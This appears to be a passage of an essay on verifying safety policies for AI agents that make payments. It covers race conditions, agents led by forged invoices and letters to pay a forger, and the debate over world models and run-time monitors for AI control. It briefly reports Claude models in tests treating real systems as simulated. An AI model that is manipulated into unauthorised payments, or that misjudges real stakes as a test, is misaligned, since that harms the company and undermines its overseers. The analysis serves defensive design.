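The proof contains no error. Let a₁ and a₂ be the two amounts, and s the total that the gate reads before the second payment. The rule requires s + a₂ ≤ 1000. If the payments come one after the other, s = a₁, so the rule gives a₁ + a₂ ≤ 1000. If they overlap, s = 0, and the rule limits only a₂. A solver can easily find this fault, but only if the author models reading, checking and recording as separate steps. The query then reduces to the earlier one, which limited only individual payments, and the solver can again return two payments of 900.

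The usual repair is to reserve the money before paying it. The gate keeps two numbers, *paid* and *reserved*, and changes them in three kinds of step:

1. *Reserve*: if paid + reserved + amount ≤ 1000, add the amount to *reserved*. Otherwise refuse the payment.
2. *Settle*: when the payment has gone through, move the amount from *reserved* to *paid*.
3. *Cancel*: if the payment has failed, subtract the amount from *reserved*.

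The invariant is now paid + reserved ≤ 1000. Reserving preserves it because the gate checks the limit first, settling leaves the sum unchanged, and cancelling lowers it. The gate reserves 900 for the first payment and refuses the second because the sum would be 1,800. Payments can overlap, but the reserve, settle and cancel steps must run one at a time. A database can ensure this by locking the two numbers during each step. If the gate runs on several servers, they must all use the same database.

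The order of a gate's steps also matters if it crashes. Verdi erased its old saved state before it had safely written the new one, so a crash in between lost data. A gate that paid first and recorded the payment afterwards could similarly crash in between and have no record of money it had already sent.

If the payment service doesn't answer within a minute, it's still unclear whether the money went out. Until someone has checked with the service, it's safer for the gate to keep the reservation, because cancelling it would let the agent exceed the limit if the money did go out. The drawback is that the user can't spend the full $1,000 if it didn't. If the agent retries, it should send the same payment number, so that a service that recognises such numbers won't pay twice.

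### Permitted acts that add up

The daily limit applies to each user separately. If the company has 30 users below level 4, their agents can pay out a total of $30,000 a day, and the proof about each user's total remains correct. A forger who wants $2,700 could send a $900 invoice to each of three of these users.

The company can add a daily total for each supplier and prove by the same induction that the total never exceeds its limit. All the agents' gates then have to share it. But the forger can use three supplier names, and nothing in the tool calls shows that the bank accounts belong to the same person.

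Different permissions can also combine. Suppose one agent may add suppliers to the company's list but not pay anyone, while another may pay only suppliers on the list. Each restriction looks sensible by itself, but together the agents can pay anybody if a forged letter persuades the first to add a name and a forged invoice persuades the second to pay it. A solver that checks each policy separately can't find this sequence. If the author puts both agents into one formal model, the solver can find it as an ordinary two-step trace, like the two payments of 900 in the earlier section. But the author has to know which agents affect one another, and in a large company new agents may appear every week.

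### Harms the policy never mentions

Suppose an agent working for a level 5 user pays nine $10,000 bills a week early to clear a backlog. The next day the company can't pay its staff. Every payment was within the rules, the supplier was genuine and the user was senior enough. The policy has no variable for upcoming wages, so no query about the policy could have revealed the problem.

Software safety specialist Nancy Leveson wrote, in a column quoted by the blogger egdaylight, that virtually all accidents involving software come from unsafe requirements. If so, most of the danger is in what a policy fails to require, which is where a consistency check helps least.

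Fonseca and colleagues suggest deliberately breaking the system as a partial remedy. They changed seven lines of IronFleet so that it no longer recognised repeated requests, and the altered program still passed verification. The specification didn't cover a protection the programmers had thought worth building. A policy author can run a similar test by deleting one rule at a time and rerunning the invariant queries. If no query fails after a deletion, and the deleted rule was not redundant, no invariant covers that rule's purpose.

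This only identifies harms that somebody had in mind when writing a rule. For other harms, the company depends on people who know the business, reviews of near misses, and limits that keep any mistake small. A cap on the agents' total daily spending would have reduced the payroll problem even if nobody had foreseen it.

### Smith and Fetzer on models and machines

*The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985) begins with a false alarm whose cause nobody had foreseen. On 5 October 1960, an American early-warning station in Greenland reported a large number of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The station's radar had detected its own signals reflected off the rising moon. The people who met to assess the threat judged an attack unlikely, partly because the Soviet leader was in New York, and ordered no counter-attack.

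Smith argues that a proof of correctness wouldn't have prevented the false alarm. A computer works from a model of its surroundings, and every model has to leave things out. For example, traffic lights that detect cars by their metal often miss bicycles. But the computer acts in the real world, which includes everything the model left out. A proof shows that a program fits the model. Smith argues that there is no comparable theory of whether the model fits the world, so a program can be "correct" and still not do what its makers intended.

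The gate has the same problem on a smaller scale. One can prove that it never allows a deletion below level 4, but not that the company can do without every record the gate lets the agent delete. Smith also describes an operator who loaded a training tape of a simulated Soviet attack, which the warning system treated as real. The Claude models in Anthropic's tests made the opposite mistake by treating real systems as simulated.

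James Fetzer made a more general objection in 1988. He argued that a proof can establish what follows from an abstract program, but that what a physical machine does when it runs the program has to be observed. One sympathiser, egdaylight, thinks most verification researchers have never taken this objection seriously and often say "program" when they mean a mathematical model of one.

In *Program and Code*, Hähnle accepts the distinction but draws a different conclusion. He uses "program" for the mathematical object and "code" for what runs on a computer, and argues that separating them refutes a well-known claim that verification is impossible. Much of this dispute seems to be about words. Both sides can agree that a proof covers the program and that tests are needed to check whether the code behaves like the program. AWS's work on Cedar, described earlier, combines proofs and tests in this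 way.

Smith's argument is harder to answer because it applies even if the code matches the program perfectly. The early-warning system could have run exactly as designed and still reported the moon as a missile attack.

### Guaranteed Safe AI and its critics

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes making a world model an explicit part of the proof. The world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier shows how far the system meets the specification within that world model. The guarantee may be a proof that covers every input, a proven upper limit on the probability of a violation, or an estimate that approaches such a limit as the computer runs longer.

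They also require the world model to cover every potential future effect relevant to the specification. The checks on agent policies are meant to cover far less. For the back-office company, the world model would have to include the nightly deletion job, overlapping payments and the date wages are due.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests alone can't justify high confidence, because an attacker may find an input that the testers missed. They point out that users bypassed ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, after months of evaluation. They also compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and better theory later helped engineers reduce the rate to below 0.4% per decade. The comparison supports building explicit models, but it is weaker support for proofs about people and organisations, whose behaviour is much less regular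 than steel's.

In his 2024 critique, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson doubts that good enough world models are achievable. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reply by a co-author of the proposal, quotes his main objections. He argues that any guarantee would concern "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world, and that a world model would need detailed data about initial conditions, which nobody has for many serious threats. He also cites the Perseverance rover, whose engineers verified properties of the lander's software but had no proof that it would land safely on Mars.

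The co-author replies that a model can be accurate without being exact. It needs to be a sound overapproximation, meaning that it allows for everything that can really happen, and perhaps for more. Suppose the company's payment records lag behind, so that the true total may be up to $200 higher than the recorded one:

recorded ≤ true ≤ recorded + 200

Nobody has to predict the lag. If the gate permits a payment only when recorded + amount ≤ 800, then

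true + amount ≤ recorded + 200 + amount ≤ 1000

and the daily limit holds for every lag in the range. In return, the gate will sometimes refuse a payment that was within the limit. But someone still has to establish that the lag never exceeds $200, and they can only do so by studying the accounting system.

The reply therefore adds a monitor that compares the world model's predictions with what happens and switches to a more cautious mode if they differ. If the records turned out even once to be $350 behind, the gate could stop all payments and hand them to a person. The reply also describes a design in which a capable controller runs only as long as a simple, trusted one could still bring the system back to safety, so the proof has to look only a few steps ahead. Both ideas work best when mistakes are reversible. A company can hold payments for an hour before releasing them, but it can't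 recall an email that a customer has read. Smith argued similarly in 1985 that acting shows how good a model was, provided that one can recover from small errors.

Readers of *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* were divided. One commenter asked how anyone would construct a sound overapproximation of human psychology. Another called it "risible" to claim that useful overapproximations are feasible, and added that a monitor would be pointless if one believed the guarantee. The remark about monitors is mistaken, because the guarantee holds only if the world model is right, and the monitor checks whether it is. The question about psychology is much more serious. A model in which a customer may do anything after reading an email is sound, but the only safe policy under it is to send no emails.

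Zac Hatfield-Dodds raised the same difficulty about biology in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, arguing that a model able to predict biological harm would need something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He broadly favoured using AI to write formally verified software, but not as a substitute for AI safety work. The reply's co-author expects that AI will also make world models much easier to build, but acknowledges that people can reasonably disagree about how soon.

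Dantas and colleagues searched for studies in May 2026 and found that run-time monitoring was the most mature way to enforce safety rules on agents, but that its guarantees covered only single steps or short sequences. No approach in their survey was at once sound, complete, scalable and faithful to the meaning of the rules while leaving the agent useful. They rated the evidence for seven of their nine main claims as very uncertain and expect further studies to produce substantially different figures.
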